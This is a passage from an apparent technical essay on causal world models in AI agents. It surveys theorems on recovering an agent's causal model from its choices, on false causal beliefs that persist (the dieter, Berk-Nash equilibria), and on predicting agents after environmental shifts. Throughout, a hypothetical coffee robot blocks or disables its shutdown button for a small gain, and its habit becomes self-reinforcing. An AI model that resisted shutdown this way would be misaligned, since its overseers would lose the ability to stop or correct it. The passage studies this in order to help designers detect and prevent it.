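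An experimenter tells the robot that the lights will stay on with probability q, and otherwise a guard will keep everybody away from the button. If the lights affect presses, the chance of a press is 0.8q. An optimal robot guesses "press" once this exceeds one half, which happens when q passes 0.625. An experimenter who didn't know the 0.8 could find it by raising q until the guess changed and then calculating 1/(2 × 0.625).

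The experimenter can do the same with the lights held off. The robot now expects no press, so the experimenter mixes in trips on which somebody is certain to press. The chance of a press is then 1 − q, and the robot's guess changes at q = 0.5. If presses instead affect the lights, holding the lights on or off leaves the chance of a press at its overall value of 0.4, so the robot starts by guessing "no press" in both cases. Mixing in certain presses makes the chance 1 − 0.6q, and the guess changes at q ≈ 0.833.

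| Lights held | Switching point if lights affect presses | Switching point if presses affect lights |
|---|---|---|
| on | 0.625 | 0.833 |
| off | 0.5 | 0.833 |

Both explanations fit the records equally well, but the best guess after an intervention depends on which one is correct. A robot that guesses optimally in every mixture must therefore have picked the correct one. In the general proof, Richens and Everitt start with the direct causes of utility and work backwards along the arrows. They hold other variables fixed so that each switching point determines one unknown probability.

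The method works because it removes the margin for error that lets an agent with a false model choose correctly. The experimenter can mix interventions until the top two options are equally good, and near that point even a tiny error in the model can change the agent's choice.

The same example shows why the error grows with regret. With the lights held on, a wrong guess costs |1.6q − 1|. A robot whose regret never exceeds δ can guess wrongly only where this cost is at most δ, so its guess changes somewhere between (1 − δ)/1.6 and (1 + δ)/1.6. The experimenter's estimate of the probability therefore lies between

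$$\frac{0.8}{1+\delta} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{0.8}{1-\delta}.$$

For a regret of 0.05, that is between 0.76 and 0.84. If the lights only raised the chance of a press from 0.78 to 0.80, a robot with this much regret could switch at the same point in both cases, in which case its guesses would not reveal the arrow.

The theorem has exceptions, though Richens and Everitt show that they require a numerical coincidence. In one exception, a variable changes the spread of the utility but not its average. Since the agent maximizes the average, it can be wrong about such a variable and still have zero regret.

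### The route from decision to shutdown

The coffee robot's original task doesn't meet the first premise, because its decision affects utility through shutdown. Richens and Everitt exclude every task in which a chance variable lies on a path from the decision to utility. The path test checks for the same kind of path, so it already rules out an instrumental control incentive on every chance variable in every task the theorem covers. The theorem covers prediction and classification, but not the tasks for which designers worry about shutdown.

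Richens and Everitt expected the theorem to extend to these tasks, since the restriction mainly simplifies the proofs. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) proves such an extension. A workshop version, *Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks* (2025), lists the assumptions behind their algorithm: the agent must be optimal, and the experimenter must already know which variables the decision affects directly, and with what probabilities. In their example, an agent controls a sprinkler and wants wet grass. The experimenter supplies the effect of the sprinkler and the rain on the grass, and the algorithm works out how likely rain is in each month. For the coffee robot, the experimenter would have to supply the effect of blocking on shutdown, which is the arrow in question.

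We can't recover all of that information from the agent's choices. Suppose one robot knows that it always keeps running when nobody presses the button, while another thinks it shuts down on half of those trips, whether or not it has blocked the button. The second robot's mistake lowers its estimates of both options' values equally, so the two robots make the same choice after every local intervention.

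But we can infer from the robot's choices how much difference blocking makes. Suppose somebody presses the button on every trip, and an engineer keeps the robot running anyway with probability 1 − q. Leaving the button alone is worth 1 − q and blocking it is worth 0.9, so an optimal robot blocks once q passes 0.1. A robot that thought blocking worked only half the time would wait until q passed 0.2, and one that thought it never worked would never block. With no engineer (q = 1), the robot that never blocks would get 0.9 less per trip than the optimal robot. A robot with low regret at every value of q must therefore be roughly right about what blocking does.

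### The experimenter's variables

In these proofs, the experimenter starts with a complete list of the chance variables and knows the utility function. The recovered model uses the variables on that list. The proofs show that the agent's policy carries the same information as a causal model in those variables, but not that the agent has a separate variable for each of them.

The experimenter also chooses which interventions to include. A robot that treats button shutdowns and door jams as one variable may be unable to represent the fact that only the jams have stopped. It could still satisfy the premise by responding correctly without understanding the announcement, but it would then have to distinguish the two events in some other way. Sufficiently broad competence therefore rules out a harmful merger, provided that the experimenter varies the merged events separately. The theorem does not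 cover a robot that discovers it can lock the door, because Richens and Everitt exclude changes that add new variables and do not intervene on the decision itself.

The recovered model contains only variables that affect utility. This is enough to find instrumental control incentives, which require a path to utility, but not to find side effects. The robot can be optimal under every change without knowing that blocking the button scratches its casing, because scratches don't affect its utility.

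### Goals that take many steps

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion by varying the agent's goals rather than its environment. The agent sees the full state of the world at each step, and its actions may change that state. Its goals consist of subgoals to achieve in order, and it can often choose between two such sequences. For example, a maintenance robot can either repair a machine through a fixed series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault. To choose well, it has to compare its chances of succeeding at each.

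The number of subgoals in the longest sequence is the goal's depth, n. The agent must succeed at every goal up to that depth with a probability of at least 1 − δ times the best possible. Its policy then determines an estimate $\hat{P}$ of the probability P that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state, with

$$|\hat{P} - P| \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

The proof again uses a switching point. The agent must try an action n times and choose between two goals, getting at most k successes or getting more than k. If the action works 70% of the time and n is 100, a competent agent changes its choice when k is close to 70.

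For P = 0.5 and a perfect agent, the bound is 0.1 at a depth of 51 and 0.01 at a depth of 5,001. An agent that succeeds half as often as a perfect one needs goals about twice as deep for the same bound. In principle, even an agent that usually fails must have an accurate model if it maintains the same relative performance on deep enough goals.

The bound is less informative for rare events. If P is 0.001, the error bound for a perfect agent at a depth of 51 is about 0.006, six times the probability, so such an agent could treat the event as impossible. If people press a shutdown button once in a thousand trips, competence at moderately long goals doesn't guarantee that the agent's model includes the button presses.

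Richens and colleagues prove that a short-sighted agent, whose goals all concern the next state, can be optimal without having learned the transition probabilities. Its choices can show that one action is more likely than another to produce a state, but each probability taken alone could still be anything from 0 to 1.

The method was also tested on agents that don't meet its assumptions. The environment had 20 states and five actions, and each agent learned from a record of random behaviour. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which made the theoretical bound useless. Yet the average error in the recovered model was low, and it fell roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ as the agents became competent at deeper goals. So the conclusion doesn't depend entirely on worst-case competence, at least in a small environment.

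This theorem covers the path from decision to shutdown to utility, since shutdown can be part of the state. However, it assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other with some probability. That can be true if somebody might switch the agent back on, but not if shutdown is permanent, so the theorem leaves out the case in which the agent has the most to lose from being shut down.

Pursuing new goals also takes less causal knowledge than adapting to new environments. When two parts of the state change in the same step, the transition probabilities usually don't show which affects the other. A robot could achieve all its goals without knowing whether a warning light switches off its motor or the motor switches off the light. It would need to know this only if somebody tampered with one of them.

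### Average performance and partial observation

Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, replaces worst-case competence with average regret over a set of tests, and allows agents to randomize their choices. Each test is in effect a bet between two opposite outcomes. Suppose the better bet wins with probability 0.8 and the worse with probability 0.2. An agent that picks the worse bet with probability w wins with probability 0.8 − 0.6w, so it loses a fraction 0.75w of what it could have won. If its average loss on such bets is 7.5%, it picks the worse one 10% of the time. Low average regret therefore limits how often an agent can pick the worse bet when the other is clearly better, and Nayebi uses these limits to bound the average error in the agent's transition probabilities.

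The results also extend to agents that see only part of the state. Different hidden workings can then produce the same observations, so good performance no longer determines the transition probabilities, but it does constrain the agent's memory. Suppose a robot has seen an engineer disconnect its button, and later stands in a corridor that looks unchanged. If the tests include clear bets on what happens after a press, the robot must remember the engineer's visit to do well. Goyal and Yadav, in *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*, recover a model of how observations follow from actions, but they assume that one can repeatedly reset the environment and question the agent again.

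Nayebi adds that no theorem of this kind can prove that an agent must make distinctions its goals never test. A robot that faces no bets about the button has no use for the memory of the engineer's visit, and the theorem doesn't imply that the robot must keep that memory.

### How much one goal reveals

All these agents are competent in many environments or at many goals. In *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) instead calculate how much an agent's policy reveals about its environment when the agent is optimal for a single reward function in a single environment.

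With n states and m actions, there are $m^n$ policies that pick one action for each state. Harwood and colleagues start from complete ignorance, in which all possible sets of transition probabilities are equally likely. They prove that each policy is then optimal in an equal share of the possible environments. The reason is that one can turn an environment that favours one policy into an environment that favours another by swapping the effects of actions. Learning which policy is optimal therefore narrows the possibilities by a factor of $m^n$, which amounts to

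$$n \log_2 m \text{ bits}$$

of information about the environment. The result is the same for any reward function that doesn't give every state the same reward, and whether the agent cares about the near or the distant future.

An environment with 20 states and five actions, the size Richens and colleagues tested, has 1,900 independent transition probabilities. An optimal policy provides about 46 bits of information about them in total, or about a fortieth of a bit for each. Perfect performance at one task is therefore compatible with a very wide range of environments, and an agent can achieve it with a model that fits any of them.

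### Carey's objections

Richens and Everitt hope that designers can extract a causal model from a capable agent and use it to define the agent's intentions and incentives, so that nobody has to guess the graph. Carey gives three reasons to doubt this.

Real systems don't respond well to every possible change in their environment, so we can't assume they have the model the theorem describes. Richens and Everitt accept that the premise is demanding, but expect agents that cope with fewer changes to still have part of the model. This seems right, and their proof suggests which part, since the switching points reveal a probability only if the agent performs well under the interventions that test it.

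A system may also have causal knowledge that its designers can't read, because it is spread across thousands or millions of weights. They can instead extract it from the system's behaviour, but that takes a great many questions. The running time of Ceriscioli and Mohan's algorithm grows exponentially with the number of variables, and 30 yes-or-no variables have over a billion combinations of values.

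Carey's remaining objection is that the theorem recovers only what would happen under interventions, while calculating an instrumental control incentive can require counterfactuals. Nayebi proves that even a perfect set of transition probabilities doesn't in general determine counterfactuals. The recovered graph would still be enough for the path test.

### A button that never varied in training

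Suppose nobody presses the coffee robot's button during training, so the best policy is to leave it alone. Several models lead to this policy, including the correct one. In another, the button isn't connected to anything. In a third, pressing the button stops the robot and blocking the button doesn't help.

Once the robot learns that people will press the button on half of the trips, it will block the button if its model is correct and leave the button alone if it has either of the other two models.

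A designer can't tell from perfect performance in training which model the robot has. The theorem about environmental changes requires low regret when presses and shutdowns vary, but training didn't test the robot under either kind of change. The theorem about goals requires the agent to be able to reach every state, but the robot can't reach the states that follow a press if nobody presses its button. Richens and Everitt warn that an agent can't learn a causal model that its training data don't determine.

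The robot may still have the correct model, because it may have read about shutdown buttons or learned from other switches that covering one stops people from using it. A designer therefore has no more reason to assume that the robot's model lacks the arrow from blocking to shutdown than that it includes the arrow.

The designer could settle much of this by varying the button in training: having people press it, disconnecting it on some trips, and making blocking fail on others, while telling the robot each time. If the robot then chose well in new combinations of these conditions, its model of the button would have to be close to the designer's, and the designer's graph would predict its choices. But the robot would also have learned what it gains by blocking the button, and with a penalty of only 0.1 it would block it. A designer who leaves the button out of training avoids teaching the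 robot this, but can't predict what it will do when somebody reaches for the button. Experience may not correct a false model later, because a robot that never blocks its button doesn't see what blocking does.

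## How experience can leave a wrong causal model in place

*Unintended Consequences* (Halpern, Piermont and Vierø, 2026) describes an imaginary tribe whose members perform a ritual before dawn every day because they believe the sun won't rise without it. The sun then rises, as they expected. Skipping the ritual once would prove them wrong, but they expect a utility of 9 from performing it and 0 from skipping it, so they never skip it and are as unlikely to discover their mistake as a robot that never blocks its button.

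### Steady states of causal belief

Halpern and colleagues call the tribe's situation a steady state. Their agent assigns probabilities to different causal models. In each period it takes an action, observes some of the results and updates those probabilities. If M\* is the true model, μ is the agent's beliefs and a is its action, then (μ, a) is a steady state when

$$a \in \arg\max_{a'} \mathrm{VAL}(a', \mu) \quad\text{and}\quad \mu^{a}_{M^*,u} = \mu \ \text{ for every } u \text{ that can occur.}$$

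VAL is the utility the agent expects now plus the discounted value of its later choices, including the benefit of anything it expects to learn. The letter u stands for random factors outside the agent's control, and $\mu^{a}_{M^*,u}$ stands for the agent's beliefs after it sees the action's actual results. So the action is the best one given the agent's beliefs, and seeing the results never changes those beliefs.

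The other main example is a governor in colonial India who pays a bounty for dead cobras. He expects people to hunt the snakes until none are left, which would give him a utility of −1, compared with −2 if he did nothing. But people breed cobras to collect the bounty, many escape, and he ends up with more snakes than before and a utility of −5. He can't explain this with his model, so he gives the model up and withdraws the bounty.

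The tribe and the governor each do what is best according to a false model. The governor finds out that he was wrong because his bounty has a different result from the one his model predicts, but the tribe learns nothing from its ritual because the result is the same under the false model and the true one.

The coffee robot's experience may or may not contradict its wrong model. If it believes a dead button works and blocks it, it always delivers the coffee, as its model predicts. If it believes a working button is disconnected and leaves it alone, it shuts down on half of its trips, which should be impossible under its model.

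A surprise doesn't guarantee that the agent's next model will be better. Halpern and colleagues specify in advance which model the governor would adopt after seeing something he thought impossible, and they choose the true one. If he had instead concluded that the bounty was too small, he might have doubled it.

When outcomes are random, an agent may never see anything its models rule out. In another of their examples, an agent repeatedly chooses between left and right, and each option actually succeeds half the time. The agent considers only two models. In the first, right succeeds 75% of the time and left 50%, and in the second these figures are reversed. If the agent keeps choosing right, it succeeds half the time, as the second model predicts, so it switches to left. It succeeds half the time again, as the first model predicts, and eventually switches back. It keeps switching forever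 because it never considers that the options might be equally good.

### Fitting a false graph to accurate data

The tribe lacks evidence about what happens without the ritual. But an agent can try all its actions many times, collect accurate data on each, and still keep a false causal model. This can happen if it uses the data only to estimate the strength of the arrows in its graph and never to check whether the graph has the right arrows.

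Spiegler (2016), in *Bayesian Networks and Boundedly Rational Expectations*, models an agent of this kind. It fits its graph to the true long-run distribution p using

$$p_R(x_1,\dots,x_n) = \prod_{i} p\big(x_i \mid x_{R(i)}\big),$$

where R(i) is the set of parents of variable i in the agent's graph. Each factor on the right is a true frequency. The product can still be wrong, because a false graph may leave out something that a variable depends on.

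Spiegler's main example is the dieter's dilemma, which *Economic Implications of False Causal Attribution* (2017) works out with numbers. A man decides each day whether to take a dietary supplement. His health is good half the time, whether or not he takes it. A chemical marker in his blood is abnormal only when he is unhealthy and hasn't taken the supplement. Good health is worth 1 to him and the supplement costs k, so he would do best never to take it.

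The true graph is supplement → marker ← health. The man believes supplement → marker → health, mistaking a symptom of bad health for its cause. If he takes the supplement on a fraction q of days, his records look like this:

| Supplement | Health | Marker | Share of days |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | good | normal | q/2 |
| yes | bad | normal | q/2 |
| no | good | normal | (1 − q)/2 |
| no | bad | abnormal | (1 − q)/2 |

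His health is always bad when the marker is abnormal. When it is normal, the probability of good health is

$$\frac{0.5}{0.5 + 0.5q} = \frac{1}{1+q}.$$

The marker is always normal when he takes the supplement and normal half the time when he doesn't. Following his graph, he therefore puts the probability of good health at 1/(1 + q) with the supplement and half that without it. The benefit he sees in the supplement is the difference,

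$$\frac{1}{2(1+q)}.$$

Suppose the supplement costs 0.3. If he never took it, it would seem to be worth 0.5, so he would start. If he always took it, it would seem to be worth only 0.25, so he would stop. He is indifferent when the apparent benefit equals the cost, which gives

$$q = \frac{1-2k}{2k} = \frac{0.4}{0.6} = \frac{2}{3}.$$

This agrees with Spiegler's formula, which holds for costs between 0.25 and 0.5. The man takes the supplement two days in three, believing it raises his chance of good health from 30% to 60%, when the chance is 50% either way. He averages 0.5 − 0.3 × 2/3 = 0.3 a day, and would average 0.5 if he never took it.

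In what Spiegler calls a personal equilibrium, every action the agent takes is optimal under the beliefs it gets by fitting its graph to data that its own actions produce. In the formal definition, the agent occasionally acts by mistake, so that it gets some evidence about actions it would otherwise never take.

### Why the dieter doesn't notice

The man's mistake doesn't affect his estimate of his overall health. He correctly expects good health on half of days (2/3 × 0.6 + 1/3 × 0.3 = 0.5). Spiegler later proved that a false graph always gives the correct overall frequency of each variable if any two causes of the same variable are directly linked (Ambuehl, Bhui and Thysen, 2026, *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology*). The man's graph meets this condition because no variable in it has two causes.

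He could discover the mistake by comparing his health on days with and without the supplement, but Spiegler suggests that he may not think to do this or may not have the data. Spiegler (2014), an earlier version of the 2016 article, considers agents who fill in missing values in incomplete records. The man might have one set of records linking the supplement to the marker and another linking the marker to health, but none linking the supplement directly to health.

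The resulting errors can be large. In an example from Ambuehl and colleagues, salt consumption has no correlation with length of life, but a researcher assumes that salt affects blood pressure, which affects length of life. With normally distributed variables, fitting this chain can produce an apparent correlation of up to 0.5. By adding enough intermediate variables, the researcher can push it arbitrarily close to 1.

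Experiments on people only partly support Spiegler's model. According to Ambuehl and colleagues, a 2025 study by Ambuehl and Huang put people in the dieter's position and varied the probabilities. The participants' choices moved in the direction the model predicts, but much less than it predicts. The dieter's graph implies that the supplement can affect health only through the marker, but the participants' answers were inconsistent with this. The researchers also couldn't explain the answers by assuming that people were unsure which of several graphs was right. People evidently don't just fit one fixed graph to their data, and it would be risky to assume that a trained system does.

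A false graph is sometimes harmless. An agent will estimate the effects of its action correctly if it observes nothing before choosing and its graph has an arrow from the action to every outcome it cares about, an arrow between every pair of those outcomes, and no other causes of them. The coffee robot's graph, which had no shutdown variable, was of this kind, but the dieter's is not, because it has no arrow from the supplement to health.

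### Berk-Nash equilibrium

An agent can also have the right graph but be wrong about a number it never re-estimates. *Berk-Nash Equilibrium* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2014) defines an equilibrium that covers any misspecified model and includes Spiegler's personal equilibrium as a special case.

The definition builds on a 1966 result by the statistician Berk about what someone ends up believing when none of the hypotheses they consider is true. *Learning and Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2026) gives the example of a fair coin and an observer who thinks its probability of heads must be 0.25, 0.3, 0.6 or 0.9. After enough tosses, the observer becomes almost certain that it is 0.6, the best fit of the four. If the only options are 0.25 and 0.75, which fit equally well, the observer swings forever between being almost certain of one and almost certain of the other.

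Suppose the true probability of outcome y after action a is Q(y | a), and the agent considers a set of alternatives $Q_\theta(y \mid a)$, one for each value of a parameter θ. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how badly θ fits the outcomes of action a:

$$K(\theta, a) = \sum_y Q(y \mid a)\,\log\frac{Q(y \mid a)}{Q_\theta(y \mid a)}.$$

It is zero if θ gives every outcome its true probability, and positive otherwise. If σ(a) is the share of the time the agent takes action a, the parameters that best fit its experience are

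$$\Theta(\sigma) = \arg\min_{\theta} \sum_a \sigma(a)\,K(\theta, a).$$

The action frequencies σ are a Berk-Nash equilibrium if there is a belief μ about θ that satisfies two conditions:

1. Every action with σ(a) > 0 has the highest expected payoff under μ.
2. μ gives positive probability only to parameters in Θ(σ).

In a Berk-Nash equilibrium, the agent's beliefs only have to be the best its model allows, given the actions it takes, whereas an ordinary Nash equilibrium requires them to be correct. An action the agent never takes doesn't count towards this, so its beliefs about that action can be as wrong as its model permits. Behaviour may never settle down, but Esponda and Pouzo prove that if it does, it settles into a Berk-Nash equilibrium.

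One example in their 2026 review is a worker who overestimates her own ability. Her average output is (ability + effort) × return. Suppose her ability and the return are both 1, but she is sure that her ability is 2 and uses her output to estimate the return. Her payoff is her output minus half the square of her effort, so she chooses an effort equal to her estimate of the return. She should choose 1, the true return.

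If she does, she produces 2. Since she thinks her ability is 2, she concludes that the return is 2/3 and cuts her effort to 2/3. She then produces 1.67, lowers her estimate of the return to 0.625, and cuts her effort again. Her effort settles at about 0.618, where she produces 1.618 on average, as she expects.

The worker would get evidence against her model if she varied her effort, but varied experience doesn't always correct a wrong model. Esponda and Pouzo describe a monopolist who sells an average of 34 units at a price of 2 and 2 units at a price of 10, for revenues of 68 and 20. Average sales therefore fall by 4 units each time the price rises by 1, but the monopolist is sure that they fall by between 3 and 3.5, and that they would be between 33 and 40 at a price of zero.

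If the seller always charges 2, the line that best fits his sales predicts 10 sales at a price of 10, for a revenue of 100, so he tries the higher price. In equilibrium, he charges 10 once in every 36 periods, and his best-fitting line predicts a revenue of about 66.7 at either price. No line he considers possible fits his sales at both prices, so he keeps returning to 10 however many times he has tried it, even though it brings in less than a third as much revenue as 2.

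### The merged model that supports itself

The robot that treats button shutdowns and door jams as a single variable, "interruption", makes much the same mistake as the dieter. It assumes that once it knows whether an interruption happened, its own decision carries no further information about what the interruption was worth. But disabling the button changes which interruptions happen.

While the button worked, the robot valued an interruption at 0.5, midway between a button shutdown (1) and a jam (0), so it is disappointed when disabling the button brings it 0.65 a trip instead of 0.775. One might hope that this disappointment would correct its model. But once the robot always disables the button, every new interruption is a jam, and its estimate of their value falls towards 0. It remembers that interruptions happened on half of trips when the button worked, so it calculates

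$$\text{leave: } 0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0 = 0.5,$$
$$\text{disable: } 0.75 \times 1 + 0.25 \times 0 - 0.1 = 0.65.$$

The agent's estimate for disabling the button is now exactly right, so outcomes no longer fall short of what it expects. Its estimate for leaving the button alone has fallen from the correct value of 0.75 to 0.5. Its preference for disabling the button has grown from 0.025, before it started doing so, to 0.15.

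If the robot disables the button on a fraction q of trips, the benefit it sees in doing so, before the cost, is

$$\frac{1}{4(2-q)}.$$

The apparent benefit of disabling the button rises from 0.125 if the robot never does it to 0.25 if it always does, so the habit strengthens itself even though the true benefit is zero. By contrast, the dieter's supplement seems less useful the more he takes it, so he ends up taking it only some of the time.

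As a result, two identical robots can behave differently because of their histories. Suppose the penalty for disabling the button is 0.2. A robot that has always left the button alone estimates the benefit of disabling it at 0.125, so it continues to leave it alone. A robot that has always disabled it, perhaps because the penalty used to be only 0.1, estimates the benefit at 0.25 and continues to disable it. If a designer raises the penalty from 0.1 to 0.2 after the habit has formed, the robot will keep disabling the button, even though a penalty of 0.2 from the start would have prevented the habit.

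### Exploration and varied environments

Suppose the designer makes the robot leave the button alone on one trip in ten, chosen at random. A few of the interruptions are now button shutdowns, so the robot values an interruption at about 0.09. It expects 0.545 from leaving the button alone and 0.673 from disabling it, so it still disables the button whenever it has the choice. More exploration doesn't help if the penalty for disabling the button stays at the original 0.1. Even if the robot left the button alone on every trip, it would value interruptions at 0.5 and want to disable the button, as it did at the start.

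However, the exploratory trips do produce the evidence the robot needs. It averages 0.75 on them, above the 0.545 its model predicts. If it compared its average utility under each choice, it would find 0.75 when it leaves the button working and 0.65 when it disables it, and it would stop disabling it. It could also add an arrow to its model from its decision to the value of an interruption. It would then learn that interruptions are worth 0.5 on average when the button works and 0 when it doesn't, and it would choose correctly without distinguishing a button shutdown from a jam.

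Spiegler points out that adding arrows to a true graph never biases an agent's beliefs if the agent has unlimited data. With little data, an extra arrow can represent a coincidence as a cause. The robot gets 0 or 1 on each trip when it leaves the button alone, so its average over ten such trips could easily be 0.6. It would need about 75 such trips to bring the standard error down to 0.05, half the difference it is trying to detect.

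The robot is unlikely to explore on its own. An agent that is certain of its model expects to learn nothing from exploring. Halpern and colleagues also consider an agent that suspects its models are incomplete but does not know what is missing. It assigns each action a probability of producing something inexplicable, and a value to that discovery. They note that such an agent finds exploration attractive only when the familiar options look poor. The merged robot gets what it expects on every kind of trip it chooses, so a designer would probably have to make it explore.

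Varying the environment can make the merger easier to detect. Suppose the designer keeps the button working and repairs the door on half of the trips. Interruptions are then worth 1 when the door is repaired and 0.5 when it isn't, but the robot uses the overall average of 0.67 for both. No single trip contradicts this figure, so the robot can find the error only by comparing the two conditions, and training under varied conditions doesn't guarantee that it will make this comparison.

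The designer also has to make sure the button works during these trials. If the door is repaired while the robot keeps disabling the button, there are no interruptions, and the robot's estimate of their value stays at 0.

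## What an agent's behaviour reveals about its causal model

The coffee robot uses its causal model to choose its actions, so a designer who can't inspect the model might try to infer it from the robot's choices. How well this works depends on which choices the designer can observe. A robot that ranked every possible intervention in its world would reveal nearly all of its causal model. But two robots that make the same choices in one environment may still make opposite choices in another.

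### Choices among interventions

In *Subjective Causality*, Halpern and Piermont (2024) consider a decision maker who ranks interventions, including conditional ones such as "if growth is high, raise the interest rate". They prove that the rankings satisfy five axioms if and only if there is a causal model, a probability for each state of the outside factors, and a utility for each outcome such that the decision maker prefers whichever intervention has the higher expected utility. One axiom requires that causal effects never form a cycle.

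The proof uses a decision maker's indifference to infer a causal belief. Suppose the decision maker is indifferent between setting Y to y and setting both Y to y and Z to z. Also setting Z adds no value, so one can model the decision maker as believing that Z will be z anyway once Y is set to y.

For the coffee robot, the extra step could be a guarantee that it will stay on if somebody presses the button. A robot with a true model values this guarantee only if it doesn't block the button. A robot that thinks blocking is useless values the guarantee whether or not it blocks the button, and a robot that thinks nobody will press the button never values it. Offering the guarantee therefore distinguishes the last two robots, which both leave the button alone, just as the option of locking the door did.

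Even a complete ranking of an agent's plans may not fully determine its causal model. The robot that expects no press is indifferent between all plans for what to do if one happens, so its ranking doesn't reveal what it thinks a press would do. *A Representation Theorem for Causal Decision Making*, the published version of the theorem, also shows that more than one causal model fits the ranking if the decision maker is indifferent between different outcomes, such as whether the robot's casing gets scratched.

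Ambuehl and colleagues note that the method requires an impractically large number of choices. Ten yes-or-no variables, each with three options (set to yes, set to no or leave alone), give 59,049 interventions, not counting conditional ones.

In *Subjective Causality in Choice*, Ellis and Thysen (2021) instead give the agent different sets of data and observe how its choices change. In their example, a doctor decides whether to prescribe a drug that reduces plaque in the brains of Alzheimer's patients. She has records of 80 patients, some of whom also have tangles, another sign of the disease.

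| Patients | Healthy, with plaque | Healthy, without plaque |
|---|---|---|
| all | 40% | 50% |
| without tangles | 70% | 60% |
| with tangles | 30% | 20% |

The doctor's decision reveals which causal graph she uses. If she believes that plaque causes tangles, she compares all the patients and prescribes the drug. If she believes that tangles cause both plaque and ill health, she compares patients within each group, concludes that removing plaque does harm, and doesn't prescribe it.

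With enough different datasets, Ellis and Thysen can also recover what the agent cares about. But the agent's choices reveal only the common causes it adjusts for and the shortest causal paths to the outcome. A robot whose graph has a direct arrow from its decision to coffee will make the same choices whether or not the graph also has a path through shutdown. The method assumes that the agent fits its graph to the data without error.

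### Watching an agent in one environment

Designers usually have only a record of what an agent did in training. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) work out what such a record implies about the agent's choices in other environments. They assume that the agent, whatever its internal workings, behaves as if it maximizes expected utility in some structural causal model. They count as a belief any probabilistic statement derived from that model, such as "this treatment will work with probability 0.8".

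Their main assumption is grounding. An agent is grounded in an environment if, for every decision d,

$$\hat{P}_d(\mathbf{V}) = P_d(\mathbf{V}),$$

where **V** is the set of all the variables, $P_d$ gives the probabilities of their values when the agent chooses d, and $\hat{P}_d$ gives the probabilities the agent believes. Bellot and colleagues consider this reasonable for an agent trained by reinforcement learning in that environment. It can still fail. The dieter who mistook a symptom for a cause had plenty of experience but was wrong about what his supplement did.

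An observer can predict a grounded agent's choice in its training environment by calculating which decision has the highest expected utility. Predicting its choice after a change is harder, because many causal models fit the training data and may predict different effects of the change. The agent is *weakly predictable* if the observer can rule out at least one decision, because some alternative is better in every model that fits. It is *strongly predictable* if the observer can rule out every decision but one.

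### Two models that recommend opposite treatments

In Bellot and colleagues' main example, an AI system chooses between treatment 0 and treatment 1. Recovery also depends on the patient's blood pressure, which has two levels, 0 and 1. Patients belong to five equally common types, which nobody can observe. After training, the system has to treat people who also take a second drug, which fixes their blood pressure at 1. The table shows which treatments work for each type, and what two causal models predict once the second drug is in use.

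| Patient type | Usual blood pressure | Works in training | Model A, pressure fixed at 1 | Model B, pressure fixed at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | treatment 1 | treatment 1 | treatment 1 |
| 2 | 0 | treatment 1 | neither | treatment 0 |
| 3 | 0 | treatment 0 | treatment 1 | treatment 0 |
| 4 | 1 | both | both | both |
| 5 | 0 | neither | treatment 1 | treatment 0 |
| Recovery rate with treatment 0 | | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
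| Recovery rate with treatment 1 | | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

Both models fit every observation from training, where treatment 1 is better. When blood pressure is fixed at 1, treatment 1 is still better under model A, but treatment 0 is better under model B. The models differ only about patients whose blood pressure is usually 0, because nobody has seen how those patients respond when it is 1.

This is consistent with Richens and Everitt's theorem that a sufficiently adaptable agent's choices determine its causal model, because their observer sees the agent's choices in all the altered environments, including the one with blood pressure fixed at 1. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) similarly warns that a model recovered from an agent's policy may explain its behaviour without matching the real environment, and proves that observing a policy is not enough to identify the model.

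### When an observer can rule out a decision

Bellot and colleagues' first theorem gives the exact condition for ruling out a decision after somebody fixes **Z** at **z**. Let **c** be what the agent observes when it chooses, and let utility Y lie between 0 and 1. An observer can rule out decision d\* if and only if some other decision d satisfies

$$\frac{m_d\,q_d}{q_d+u_d} \;>\; \frac{m_{d^*}\,q_{d^*}+u_{d^*}}{q_{d^*}+u_{d^*}}.$$

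The left-hand side is the lowest expected utility the agent's model could give d, and the right-hand side is the highest it could give d\*.

Among the training cases in which the agent chose d, $q_d$ is the share in which it observed **c** and **Z** already equalled **z**, and $m_d$ is the average utility in that share. Fixing **Z** at **z** changes nothing in these cases, so the training data determine what a grounded agent believes about them. They contribute $m_d\,q_d$ in utility.

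$u_d$ is the share of cases in which **Z** had a value other than **z**, so nobody has seen what **z** does in them. The observer must allow for the possibility that the agent expects a utility of 0 from d in all of them and a utility of 1 from d\*, so only the numerator on the right includes these unseen cases. Both denominators include them because fixing **Z** might change what the agent observes, and it could then observe **c** in any of them.

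The medical system observes nothing before it chooses, so both denominators are 1. The 40% of patients whose usual blood pressure is 1 all recover with treatment 1, and half of them recover with treatment 0. The system could believe any recovery rate for the other 60%, whose usual blood pressure is 0. It could therefore value treatment 1 at anything from 0.4 to 1, and treatment 0 at anything from 0.2 to 0.8.

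Bellot and colleagues define an agent's *preference gap* as the difference between two decisions' expected utilities under the agent's own model. The lowest possible gap in favour of treatment 1 is 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4, and the lowest in favour of treatment 0 is 0.2 − 1 = −0.8. An observer could rule out treatment 0 only if the first figure were above zero, and treatment 1 only if the second were. Both are negative, so the system could choose either treatment.

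The observer could rule out treatment 0 if patients with a usual blood pressure of 1 made up more than two thirds of all patients and the treatments worked as well for them as they do now. But if **Z** had the value **z** in half of the training cases or fewer, whichever decision the agent made, the inequality can never hold, because the unseen cases could always outweigh the seen ones. An observer who relies on grounding in one environment therefore can't rule out any decision when a change makes a formerly rare situation universal, and designers often worry about such changes.

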